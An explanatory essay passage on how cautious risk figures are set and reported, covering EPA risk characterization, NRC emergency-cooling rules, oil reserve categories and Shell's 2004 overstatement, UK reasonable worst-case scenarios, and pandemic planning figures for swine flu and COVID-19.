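In February 1992 Henry Habicht, EPA's deputy administrator, complained in a memorandum to the whole agency (*EPA Memorandum from Henry Habicht*) that risk assessments had often been reduced to a single number by the time they reached decision-makers and the public. Many people did not realise that a risk of one in a million for an average person meant something different from the same risk for the most exposed person. From then on, EPA's assessments had to describe both the middle and the high end of the range of individual risks, as well as the risks to highly exposed or susceptible groups and the harm to the population as a whole.

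Assessors could use the mean or the median as the central figure if they labelled it clearly, and were to give both if the two differed substantially. The high-end figure had to be above about the 90th percentile of the population but no higher than the risk to the person most at risk. Habicht distinguished it from a "bounding estimate", which deliberately overstates exposure so that assessors can say the risk is no greater, and from a "worst case scenario", a combination of conditions so unlikely that it may not apply to any actual person.

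Assessors with good data could read the high-end figure from the distribution or estimate it by simulation. Those with limited data were to set one or a few of the most important inputs at or near their maximum and leave the rest at their means. Habicht warned that maximising every input would almost always give an exposure higher than anyone actually experiences. Assessors also had to avoid inconsistent combinations, such as a very light person who eats a lot.

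In the three-factor example, setting one factor at its 95% quantile and the other two at their means gives the 92% quantile of the risk. Two high factors give the 98% quantile, and three give the 99.8% quantile. This rule of thumb is only approximate. If the log standard deviation of each factor is 0.3 instead of 0.8, one high factor gives only the 87% quantile, which is below Habicht's target.

*Implementing the Deputy Administrator's Risk Characterization Memorandum* (Longest and Diamond, 1992) applied the policy to Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Superfund assessors call the high-end figure the "reasonable maximum exposure", meaning the highest exposure they reasonably expect at a site, and the central figure the "central tendency exposure". For a contaminated well, they might calculate the first by assuming that a resident drinks a large amount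 of water every day for decades, and the second by assuming that the resident drinks an average amount and moves away sooner.

The two estimates reflect differences between people, such as how much they drink and how long they stay, not scientific uncertainty about the chemical. Habicht wanted assessors to discuss that uncertainty separately, and gave the upper confidence limit on potency as an example. If an assessor multiplies both exposures by the same upper-bound potency, the "central" risk is the upper-bound risk to a typical person. Someone who took it for a best estimate of that person's risk would repeat the mistake the policy was meant to prevent.

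EPA still presents the 1992 policy as the basis of its approach. The agency says its updated *Guidance For Risk Characterization* is not substantially revised, although the update puts more emphasis on explaining default assumptions, the standard choices that assessors make when data are missing.

### Realistic calculations of nuclear accidents

American nuclear regulators had found a different way to make caution visible. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, cooling water escapes and the fuel heats up. An emergency system must then keep the fuel's metal cladding below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a plant, the owner had to show by calculation that the system could do this. Since 1974, federal rules called Appendix K had prescribed many of the assumptions, including that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power.

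By the late 1980s, years of experiments had shown that the cladding would stay much cooler than Appendix K calculations implied. The NRC therefore changed the rule, explaining in the Federal Register (1988) that excessive caution had raised the cost of electricity by restricting how some reactors could run. It could also lead to poorer emergency systems and procedures, because engineers were designing them for an accident that would not unfold as calculated.

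Under the new option, a plant's owner calculates what would realistically happen, compares the model with experiments and estimates the uncertainty of the result. The owner must then show a "high level of probability" that the temperature would stay within the limit. The NRC considered the 95% quantile adequate. Suppose the best estimate of the peak temperature is 1,600°F and the 95% quantile is 1,900°F. The plant passes, and the regulator can see that 300°F of the calculated temperature is an allowance for uncertainty. Under Appendix K, the allowance was spread through the assumptions, so nobody could tell from the result how large it was. Analysts can also use the 59-run method from the previous section, which gives a 95/95 bound.

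One member of the public objected that the NRC was acting only to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied that such margins had served the public well when knowledge was poor, but that keeping unnecessary ones used up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It did estimate that a 5% increase in power would be worth between $18 million and $127 million to a plant over time. It also judged a large pipe break so improbable that the choice of method would have little effect on the public's risk.

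The realistic calculations also let the NRC measure how cautious the old ones were. Research had shown that one formula approved in Appendix K, the Dougall–Rohsenow correlation, could overstate how well the fuel would cool. The NRC removed it from the approved list but let plants keep using it in existing models, because comparisons with its own best-estimate computer codes had shown that those models were still very cautious overall. To limit how far that margin could shrink, the permission ended if later changes lowered a model's calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more. Finkel had argued that caution in one place could make up for a lack of it in another, and the NRC had checked that it did in this case.

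Owners also had to report errors in either direction. If corrections to a model changed the peak temperature by more than 50°F in total, the owner had to tell the NRC within 30 days. Corrections of 40°F upwards and 40°F downwards counted as 80°F. Some companies wanted to report only errors that had made the result too low. The NRC refused, because a large error in either direction cast doubt on the whole model. Bank supervisors, by contrast, penalise a VaR only when it is too low.

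The NRC did not require owners to switch, and most were slow to do so. When it asked in 1987 whether it should phase out Appendix K, several commenters replied that this would be unfair to any owner who had nothing to gain financially from a realistic analysis. Appendix K spares owners the work of estimating uncertainty, so those whose plants can pass with it have little reason to do more. When the NRC amended Appendix K in 2000, it noted that most evaluations of emergency cooling still followed the prescribed assumptions. Appendix K, titled *ECCS Evaluation Models*, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

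### Proved, probable and possible oil

Oil companies estimate how much they will recover from a field long before they finish producing from it. Investors lose money if there is less oil than the company said, so the cautious figure is a low one. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018) sets out the industry's standard categories, which form a series of totals from cautious to optimistic. Each total includes the one before, as the society's *Glossary of Terms Used in Petroleum Reserves/Resources Definitions* explains. The society and the World Petroleum Council attached probabilities to these totals in 1997, according to the society's *In Pursuit of the Common Code* (2017).

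The last column below is for an imaginary field whose recoverable oil follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 million barrels and a log standard deviation of 0.4.

| Total | Reserves included | Chance of recovering at least this much | Example (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1P | Proved | 90% | 60 |
| 2P | Proved and probable | 50% | 100 |
| 3P | Proved, probable and possible | 10% | 167 |

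The 1P figure is therefore the 10% quantile and the 2P figure is the median. A reader with all three figures can see the best guess and how uncertain it is. The industry's 2018 glossary, which PetroWiki reproduces, calls the 50% figure the most realistic choice if a company reports only one.

Adding up proved reserves gives a total that is more cautious than the individual figures, as happened with the regional storm figures. If a company has ten such fields and their outcomes are independent, its proved reserves add up to 600 million barrels, but there is a 90% chance that the fields together will yield at least about 900 million. In practice fields share some risks, such as a low oil price, so the gap between the two totals is smaller. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, object to adding across categories for a different reason.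 They say that companies should not combine separate single-value estimates of proved, probable and possible reserves into one total, because the categories differ in certainty (SEC 2017).

For many years the SEC normally let companies disclose only proved reserves in their filings. It defined these as quantities that the data show, with "reasonable certainty", can be recovered under existing economic and operating conditions. Under its current rules, if a company uses probabilities, reasonable certainty means at least a 90% chance. Investors who relied on the filings therefore got the cautious figure without the central one.

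### Shell's proved reserves

Between January and May 2004, the oil company Shell announced that 4.47 billion barrels, or 23%, of the reserves it had reported as proved at the end of 2002 did not meet the SEC's definition. The total counts gas as the equivalent amount of oil. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004) describes how this happened. Shell agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

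Investors watch an oil company's replacement ratio, which is the proved reserves it adds in a year divided by the oil it produces. Shell's ratio lagged behind its competitors' in the 1990s, and in 1997 the company set up a team to examine whether its reporting was too conservative. In 1998 Shell changed its internal guidelines so that its local companies would raise proved reserves in "mature" fields to the "expectation" volume, Shell's central estimate. Mature fields were generally those that had already produced more than 30% of the expected volume. Nearly 40% of the proved reserves that Shell added in 1998 came from this change. Shell told the public only that "estimation methods have been refined during 1998".

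The change had some logic, because engineers learn more about a field as it ages, and the cautious figure should move towards the central one. But some of Shell's local companies raised the cautious figure without doing the analysis to support it. In Oman, the change added 251 million barrels at the end of 2000. A few months later, production there began to fall steeply, and Shell eventually removed 393 million barrels from its proved reserves in the country.

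Replacing a cautious figure with a central one explains only part of the overstatement. The new guideline added somewhat more than 1.2 billion barrels between 1998 and 2001, which accounts for at most about a quarter of the overstatement at the end of that period. Much of the rest came from the assumptions behind the figures. Shell had counted more than 550 million barrels in Gorgon, an Australian gas field, with no contract to sell the gas and no firm plan to develop it, and none of its partners in the field had done the same. Even a volume with a 90% chance of being recovered is not a cautious figure if the company may never build the pipeline. In Nigeria, Shell's figures depended on production forecasts that, according to an internal presentation, seemed to have been "reverse engineered" to support them.

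The SEC's staff had described a way to check proved reserves over time. If the figures are cautious, later data should raise them much more often than lower them. Shell weakened this check by instructing staff, in its guidelines, to be careful about removing reserves so as to "minimize fluctuations" in the total. Its only internal reserves auditor worldwide was a retired engineer who worked part-time, had no staff, and reported to the managers whose figures he was checking. He visited each local company about once every four years, or less often, and between January 1999 and September 2003 he rated none of them unsatisfactory.

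Senior managers knew of the problem well before the announcement. In February 2002 a note to Shell's managing directors said the company's guidelines no longer fully matched the SEC's rules. It identified about 1 billion barrels at risk because projects might not go ahead and another 1.3 billion because licences might expire before the barrels could be produced. Shell removed none of them at the time. When it corrected its figures, its replacement ratio for 1998 to 2002 fell from 100% to about 80%.

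Shell could report less cautious figures as "proved" reserves because it had written its own instructions for applying the term. The definition mattered once regulators enforced it. Shell paid $150 million to settle with the American and British authorities (Lorenzetti, 2004, *US, UK regulators confirm Shell reserves settlement; investigations linger*). The chairman and the head of exploration and production resigned at the boards' request. Shell also brought in outside reserves experts and began auditing every major local company each year.

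A central estimate in the same filings would have made the 1998 change much easier to notice, because proved reserves in the mature fields would have risen to meet the central figure. Starting with reserves for 2009, the SEC has allowed companies to disclose probable and possible reserves in their filings. Hart Energy's *Reserve Reporting Rules* quotes analysts who pointed out that companies already gave investors such figures informally in presentations, but would face heavier penalties for exaggerating them in an official filing. Disclosure is voluntary, so a company can still omit the central figure.

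## The reasonable worst-case scenario in UK risk planning

In British emergency planning, a government department describes a reasonable worst-case scenario (RWCS) for each serious danger, from river floods to cyber attacks. The department first decides how bad an event the country should prepare for, then estimates how likely such an event is. An oil company that uses probabilities to estimate its proved reserves works in the opposite order, starting from a 90% chance and working out the volume that matches it.

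These scenarios appear in the National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 95 risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines an RWCS as the "worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), the scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen. That edition was written for emergency planners, businesses and academics, not the general public.

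### How a department makes a scenario

Each risk belongs to a department, which in most cases would also lead the response. Internal UK government guidance, apparently written in 2019, sets out what the department had to do. The risk first had to qualify for the list. For accidents and natural hazards, this generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event happening in the next year. (Elsewhere the guidance gives this threshold as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too low.) For attacks, it meant credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the ability to carry one out, and that the country was vulnerable.

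The department then drafted a "challenging yet plausible" version of the event, using sources such as intelligence reports, datasets and past cases. Every department had to describe a reasonable worst case so that nobody would compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Departments could consult scientists, industry and the intelligence agencies, and expert groups reviewed the risks that affected several parts of government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), these experts correct or add to the department's information, point out uncertainties and help to resolve inconsistent scores.

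The scenario is scored for impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5, only after that. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) follows the same order for health hazards.

The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. The steps between scores are large. On the 2020 register's scale, reproduced in the Royal Academy of Engineering's 2023 report *Building resilience*, the lowest level covered up to about 8 deaths and the highest covered anything above 1,000, so scenarios with 2,000 and 800,000 deaths would have had the same score for deaths.

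For hazards such as storms and accidents, the likelihood score is based on the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious threats such as terrorism, the period is two years, because threats can change much faster. Analysts estimate the likelihood of an attack by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The last two columns of the table below convert the bands into chances per year, assuming the risk stays constant.

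| Score | Chance within the period | Hazards: chance per year | Threats: chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13% |

The government plots hazards and threats on one chart so that readers can compare them, but a threat on the boundary between two likelihood scores is about two and a half times as likely in any one year as a hazard on the same boundary. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare. The 2020 register applied the same five bands to the chance of a risk occurring within a single year. A hazard with a steady 2% chance a year would have scored 3 then but would score 4 now, because its chance over five years is 9.6%.

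The verbal labels are also confusing. The 2026 guide calls a likelihood score of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance, "high". The 2025 register lists the scores beside the standard terms used by British intelligence analysts, which label the same range "highly unlikely". Both labels make sense in context, since every event in the register is fairly unlikely, but a reader who saw only one could be badly misled.

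### Why the scenario has no fixed quantile

The likelihood score is the chance that the specific scenario will happen, so a pandemic of some kind is more likely than the pandemic in the scenario. Any exact sequence of events has almost no chance of happening, so the percentage presumably means the chance of something about as bad or worse.

UK risk planning does not set the reasonable worst case at a fixed quantile. Under the 2019 guidance, one reasonable worst case could have a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the coming year and another a chance above 1 in 4. This is like a bank reporting value-at-risk at the 99.999% level for one portfolio and below the 75% level for another, under the same name.

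Using one tail level for every risk can hide rare but severe events. If an event has less than a 5% chance of happening in five years, the 95% quantile of its damage over that period is zero, just as the 99% VaR was zero for a bond with a 0.8% chance of default. Planners who relied on that quantile would make no preparations for a national power failure, which the government considers unlikely but catastrophic.

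They could instead set the tail level on the assumption that the event happens, for example by describing a flood worse than nine in ten floods of its kind. This is feasible where records are long, but much harder for an attack that nobody has attempted. The Royal Academy of Engineering noted that the likelihood of such events is especially difficult to quantify.

A scenario can also include details that a quantile leaves out. The RWCS for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with essential services such as electricity and telecommunications lost for several weeks. A hospital can use this scenario to decide how much generator fuel to store, but not the 95% quantile of the cost of flooding.

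### The pandemic entry for 2026

The pandemic scenario in the 2026 register assumes an unknown pathogen, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X". Before 2023, the scenario was an influenza-like pandemic. In the 2026 scenario, up to half the population falls ill, or about 35 million of the UK's roughly 69 million people. The UK government gives this scenario the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. That is equivalent to 1.0–5.6% a year, or one such pandemic every 18 to 98 years on average.

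Suppose the true chance of the scenario is 10% over five years. A care home manager still can't tell how likely a milder pandemic is. The 10% could come from a 40% chance of a pandemic and a one-in-four chance that it would be as bad as the scenario, or from a 12% chance of a pandemic and a five-in-six chance that it would be that bad. In the first case, a milder pandemic is three times as likely as the one in the scenario, so the manager would want plans that work well for both. In the second, a plan for the scenario alone would cover most pandemics.

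The manager can't calculate an expected number of cases either. Multiplying 50% by 10% gives 5% of the population, but this leaves out milder pandemics. The government adds that the share who fall ill could be higher or lower than 50%, depending on the pathogen. A central estimate, such as the median share in pandemics of this kind, would be much more informative for the manager.

### An American "reasonable worst case" with a fixed quantile

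The US National Hurricane Center uses almost the same phrase for something much more precise. When a hurricane approaches the Atlantic or Gulf coast, the centre publishes a map of how high the sea might rise above normally dry ground. The centre's *Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2016) calls these heights a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and defines them as levels that the water has about a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding at each location.

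The centre calculates them from its official forecast of the hurricane's path and strength. A computer model simulates hundreds of variations on that forecast, based on the errors in past forecasts. If 50 out of 500 equally likely simulations put more than nine feet of water at a particular harbour, the map would show nine feet there. UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, teaches forecasters that this 10% level is a reasonable worst case but not an absolute one.

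The American 10% is the chance that the water will rise higher than the map shows, given that a hurricane is already on its way, whereas a British likelihood of 10% is the chance that the whole disaster will happen within the next five years. Residents can use the map to decide whether to leave, and British planners can use the register to decide what to stockpile. But the planners can't tell from the likelihood score how often a disaster of that kind would be worse than the scenario.

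The map's 1 in 10 chance applies to each place separately. A hurricane can't strike every town on a coast with full force, so the map will usually show more flooding than a single storm could cause. An official who added up all the flooded homes would compound the caution, as happens when regional storm figures are added together. But the chance that the water exceeds the map somewhere on the coast is higher than 1 in 10, because there are many places where it could happen.

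After enough storms, anyone can check whether the water exceeded the mapped height at about one location in ten, much as bank supervisors backtest VaR. The severity of a British scenario has no such test, because no particular share of events is supposed to be worse. The likelihood scores are easier to test. If twenty independent scenarios each had a 10% chance of happening over five years, about two should happen. But somebody would still have to judge whether a ten-day flood in a medium-sized town counted as the scenario.

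### Swine flu in 2009

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was the first major public test of a reasonable worst case. That July, the Department of Health told the health service to plan for up to 30% of the population falling ill and up to 0.35% of those people dying. In a population of about 62 million, that meant up to 65,000 deaths. Newspapers and broadcasters put that number in their headlines. The government had reduced the figure to 19,000 by September and to 1,000 by October. The final official count was 457 deaths.

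The planning figure was therefore about 140 times the number who died. It may still have been reasonable in July, since nobody knew then how deadly the virus was and a cautious figure should usually turn out too high. But it was calculated by multiplying a high estimate of how many people would fall ill by a high estimate of the share of them who would die, so the caution compounded. The figure had no stated probability to show readers how cautious it was meant to be, and the headlines didn't give a central estimate beside it.

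Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the response in 2010 and judged it proportionate and effective overall. But she thought officials and ministers had expected too much from mathematical models early in the pandemic, when data were scarce.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was more critical in 2011. It worried that the government set its reasonable worst cases partly by what it could afford to prepare for, rather than by evidence about what might happen. It also wanted the government to familiarise the public with "most probable" scenarios, which would have put a central estimate beside figures such as 65,000.

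The committee was right that cost affects the choice of scenario, since the government itself says an RWCS is meant for proportionate planning. That is fine if ministers openly decide how much risk to prepare for, but it becomes a problem when readers mistake the result for a scientific finding about how bad the event could be.

The government kept the reasonable worst case as its standard for planning. In November 2011 the Department of Health published a new strategy for pandemic flu, which assumed that 50% of the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* calculates that this would mean up to 837,500 deaths in the population of 2020, nearly thirteen times the figure that had alarmed the press in 2009. The strategy also gave a lower figure for the capacity that the government wanted. Planners were to aim to cope with between 210,000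 and 315,000 extra deaths over as little as fifteen weeks. Readers would have had to know that this lower range did not describe the danger.

### One scenario or several

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review how the government assessed national risks. The Academy's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023) lists the questions it had to answer, including whether each risk should have a single reasonable worst-case scenario or several scenarios, and what the alternatives would add. The Academy consulted more than 130 people and organisations and gave the government 13 recommendations later in 2021.

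One of the Royal Academy of Engineering's recommendations was to develop a range of scenarios for each risk. It found that the existing method seemed to assume that a country ready for the worst case could also manage milder, more likely versions. The Academy wanted planners to challenge that assumption, because different versions of an event can require different responses. For example, a two-week flood in one city calls for mass evacuation and shelter, while a winter of small floods in scattered villages calls for pumps and crews in many places at once.

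A single scenario can also make a risk look less likely than it is. Suppose a department could describe three different attacks on the water supply, each with an independent 10% chance. If it chose only one for the register, the risk would score 4 for likelihood. But the chance that at least one of them will happen is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which would score 5.

The Academy also recommended giving likelihood less weight. It argued that likelihood is hard to estimate for rare events and attacks, and that assessments based on likelihood tend to draw more attention to frequent events. In its view, decisions should depend mainly on how much harm an event would do and how well prepared the country is. As a more radical option, the Academy suggested piloting a chart with impact on one axis and preparedness on the other. A risk would move across the chart as the country prepared for it, so ministers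 could see whether their spending had made any difference.

A chart without likelihood would leave out information that ministers need to choose between risks. Suppose the country is equally unprepared for two equally catastrophic events, one with a 20% chance and the other with a 0.1% chance. Both would appear at the same point on the chart, although a government with money to prepare for only one should almost certainly choose the first. The Academy accepted part of this objection, as it thought likelihood still mattered for natural hazards with good records and for responses that cannot expand quickly. It suggested that the chart might include some indication of likelihood but did not investigate how.

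The practical objection to using more scenarios is the staff time they would take. Assessing 95 scenarios for seven kinds of harm takes 665 impact assessments, and three scenarios for each risk would take nearly 2,000, along with more expert review. The Academy acknowledged that a broader set of scenarios would need adequate resources, and that local emergency planners already found it hard to keep up with changes. The 2019 guidance had discouraged departments from submitting several scenarios with very similar consequences. Limiting the extra work to the most serious risks, as the Academy's general principles for good practice suggest, would considerably reduce the staff time needed.

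The UK government adopted some of this advice. In a 2022 reply to a House of Lords committee, it said it had considered the Academy's review but also defended the strengths of a "single, consistent methodology". From 2023 the register included additional scenarios for a risk if they would have substantially different effects or need significantly different planning. The government also shifted slow-moving dangers, such as climate change and the effects of AI, to a separate assessment, as the Academy had recommended.

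With the 2025 edition, the government began to update risks whenever the evidence changed instead of on a fixed cycle. It also said it was reshaping its reasonable worst cases to include "multiple and varied scenarios". The Covid-19 Inquiry had already recommended moving away from relying on single scenarios, according to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 report* (2024).

The 2026 register still plots impact against likelihood. When it gives several scenarios for one risk, they sometimes describe different events instead of different severities. Flooding, for example, has separate entries for the sea, rivers and surface water. A pandemic has a single entry, in which up to half the population falls ill.

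## The reasonable worst case during COVID-19

Before COVID-19, the UK's national risk assessments also had a single pandemic entry, which was for influenza. Another entry covered outbreaks of other new diseases, with a reasonable worst case of at most about 1,000 deaths. COVID-19, caused by a new coronavirus, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, far more than in the new-disease scenario but far fewer than in the influenza one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Baroness Hallett, reported on this planning in July 2024. In November 2025 it reported on ministers' decisions during the pandemic, when they were using new worst cases.

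### Two scenarios with opposite assumptions

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry compares the scenarios in three successive assessments:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: other casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | half the population | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
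| 2019 | 820,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019 the influenza figure was 4,100 times the figure for other diseases. Part of the gap arose because planners based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002 and spread much less easily than influenza. They also made opposite assumptions about the response. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because the effect would be "difficult to predict", but in the scenario for other diseases they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak.

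The two entries had the same label, so a reader comparing them would have concluded that only influenza could cause a catastrophe. The reader could not have told from the smaller number how many people might die if contact tracing failed.

The evidence for the smaller number was also thin. It came from February 2013 advice in which an expert committee on dangerous pathogens called an outbreak on that scale "likely" and "probable", and said it could not yet estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. By that description, 200 deaths was closer to a central estimate than to a worst case. The Inquiry says the health department made a significant error by basing the scenario only on SARS.

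The influenza figure could also mislead if combined with a probability. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his first-day briefing gave a 3% chance of a pandemic in any year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century, and 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. The 3% covers pandemics of any severity, and two of those three, in 1957 and 1968, were far milder than the worst case. A minister who multiplied 3% by 750,000 would get 22,500 expected deaths a year, which would be right only if every pandemic were as bad as the worst case.

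### The Inquiry's findings and the officials' defence

The Inquiry found five major flaws in how the UK assessed risk. Two directly concern reasonable worst-case scenarios. Officials relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and planned to deal with the effects of the disease instead of preventing its spread. They also neglected knock-on effects, overlooked long-term harm to vulnerable people, and did too little to connect the assessment with a plan.

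Hancock called the second flaw a failure of "doctrine", because planners assumed that large numbers of people would fall ill and did not consider how to prevent it. John Edmunds, a disease modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, attributed this to the largely unmitigated scenario. If planners take 820,000 deaths as given, they will think about hospital beds and mortuaries before they think about mass testing. They also have no reason to study the side effects of a lockdown they don't expect to impose.

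Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed with Hancock. He thought the government had paid too little attention to stopping a pandemic, but he also thought it sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails. An estimate without countermeasures is useful for making that plan and for judging what countermeasures are worth. If testing and isolation would reduce deaths from 820,000 to 200,000, planners would need both figures to see that those measures could save 620,000 lives. The assessments gave them only the figure without countermeasures.

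Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in October 2013 that officials did not consistently use the risk assessment to make decisions about prevention. He raised the point with the Cabinet Office twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment agreed that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, but did not want it to reduce the document's "agility".

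Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, defended the approach. Hammond argued that nobody could plan for everything, so the government used scenarios to identify the capabilities it needed and then relied on adapting those capabilities quickly. Multiple pandemic scenarios would have required more staff than the unit had. Officials could also point out that experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest large-scale threat to health.

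This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects planners to foresee every disease, but the Inquiry's main complaint was narrower. It held that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, and it rejected the claim that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable contemplation. One more scenario would have covered it. Planners also can't adapt quickly unless they have something to adapt, and a plan that assumed widespread infection gave nobody a reason to build a large system for testing and tracing.

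Some of the failure was unrelated to how officials chose scenarios. Assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans that two public health agencies had written for their own use, one for SARS in 2003 and one for MERS in 2014. The Inquiry is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

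### The 80% scenario in early 2020

In *Module 2 Report*, a statement on the Inquiry's second report, Hallett says that all four UK governments knew early in 2020 of a scenario in which up to 80% of the population would catch the new virus. Hallett nevertheless calls February 2020 "a lost month". The month may have been lost because the words "worst case" made the scenario seem remote.

A standard formula shows how remote it was. Suppose each infected person infects R others at the start of an epidemic, and nobody changes their behaviour or has any immunity. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, then satisfies

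z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

If R is 2, the share of people eventually infected, z, is about 80%, and if R is 2.5, it is about 89%. Most estimates of R in early 2020 were between 2 and 3. The formula somewhat overestimates z because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and it ignores the fact that frightened people stay at home without being ordered to. Even so, 80% was close to a central estimate of what would happen if the virus spread in Britain and nobody responded.

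The scenario was a worst case only in the sense that something might prevent it. In January the virus might still have failed to spread widely outside China, but that became less likely each week, leaving action by governments and the public as the main thing that could prevent the scenario. A minister who assumed the scenario was unlikely because it was called a worst case would have been relying on measures they had not yet ordered.

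Graham Medley co-chaired SPI-M-O, the group of academic and government modellers that advised on the epidemic. He told the Inquiry that it was clear as early as February that the NHS was going to be overwhelmed, and that civil servants would have been aware of the concern, according to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. The NHS could be overwhelmed well before 80% of the population had caught the virus.

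The number of deaths depended just as much on the share of infected people who would die. If 80% of 67 million people caught the virus, about 536,000 would die at a fatality rate of 1%, and about 54,000 at 0.1%. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published its first estimate of this rate on 11 February, but SPI-M-O did not include one in its consensus statement until after 1 March. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson blames the delay on the "conservatism" of the advisory groups, which wanted comparable estimates from several independent teams. Waiting for agreement was scientifically cautious, but it delayed a warning.

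Medley estimated that reaching consensus added at most two days. Hallett (2025) accepts in the Inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, that this delay was worthwhile. Medley's account is compatible with Ferguson's if Medley meant the time taken to agree a statement from estimates that several groups had already produced, and Ferguson meant the wait for those estimates.

Ministers also had little help in judging how likely anything was. SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, only occasionally recorded a level of confidence in its minutes. Whitty told the Inquiry that the group should have distinguished high from low confidence more thoroughly from the beginning. Without this, ministers had to rely on the scenario's name. The last pandemic for which officials had used that name was swine flu, which killed far fewer people than the planning figure.

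The label probably did some harm, but it was not the only reason for the delay. In 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Even ministers who took the 80% figure seriously would have found few worked-out ways to prevent that many infections. Edmunds told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear in early March whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers therefore had no detailed estimates of what a lockdown could achieve while the modellers waited to hear which measures they would consider.

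### The winter scenario that came too soon

In July 2020 the government agreed a new reasonable worst case for the coming winter. SPI-M-O compared the epidemic with this scenario in statements of 30 September, 14 October and 21 October, and by October the epidemic was exceeding it. On 14 October the group estimated that between 43,000 and 74,000 people in England were catching the virus each day. The scenario had 12,000 to 13,000 infections a day throughout that month, so the estimate was about three to six times as high.

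A bank would count this as an exceedance and would know how often to expect one. The winter scenario had no stated probability of being exceeded, so nobody could say whether the country had been unlucky or the planners had made the scenario too mild. The government had not published the scenario, but Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, said that it had leaked. The document belonged to the Cabinet Office, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Clark that scientists could not release it.

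Modellers began work on a replacement. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) describes how four academic groups, one working with Public Health England, ran their models between 9 and 19 October. Their task was to describe "a reasonably bad winter" on these assumptions:

- R started between 1.3 and 1.5, roughly its level in late September and early October.
- More contact between people in winter raised transmission by about 10%.
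- The government added no measures to those of early October, so the models excluded the tiers of local restrictions that it introduced in the middle of the month.
- Anyone who had recovered from the virus was permanently immune.

The last assumption was optimistic, so the modellers had not chosen the most pessimistic option each time. The results were very sensitive to R. If each round of infection takes six days and few people are immune, an R of 1.3 multiplies daily infections by about 14 over 60 days, and an R of 1.5 multiplies them by about 58. A 10% rise in transmission multiplies either result by a further 2.6. SPI-M-O therefore advised readers to treat these scenarios as qualitative. Overall, it concluded that an epidemic on this course would peak in December at around 2,000 deaths a day in England.

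### The slide of 31 October

On 31 October the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second national lockdown for England. At the same press conference, Vallance showed the four groups' curves on a slide that described them as scenarios and not forecasts. The highest curve, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day. The other three peaks were within about 20% of one another, and none was much more than half as high.

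Three days later, on the eve of the parliamentary vote, MPs questioned Vallance and Whitty (Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). Andrew Griffith, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the highest curve implied around 1,000 deaths a day by the time of the hearing. Vallance recalled the previous day's total as about 138. Whitty warned that Monday figures are always low, and later put the recent level in the mid-200s. Even by Whitty's figure, the curve was about four times too high within weeks of the modelling.

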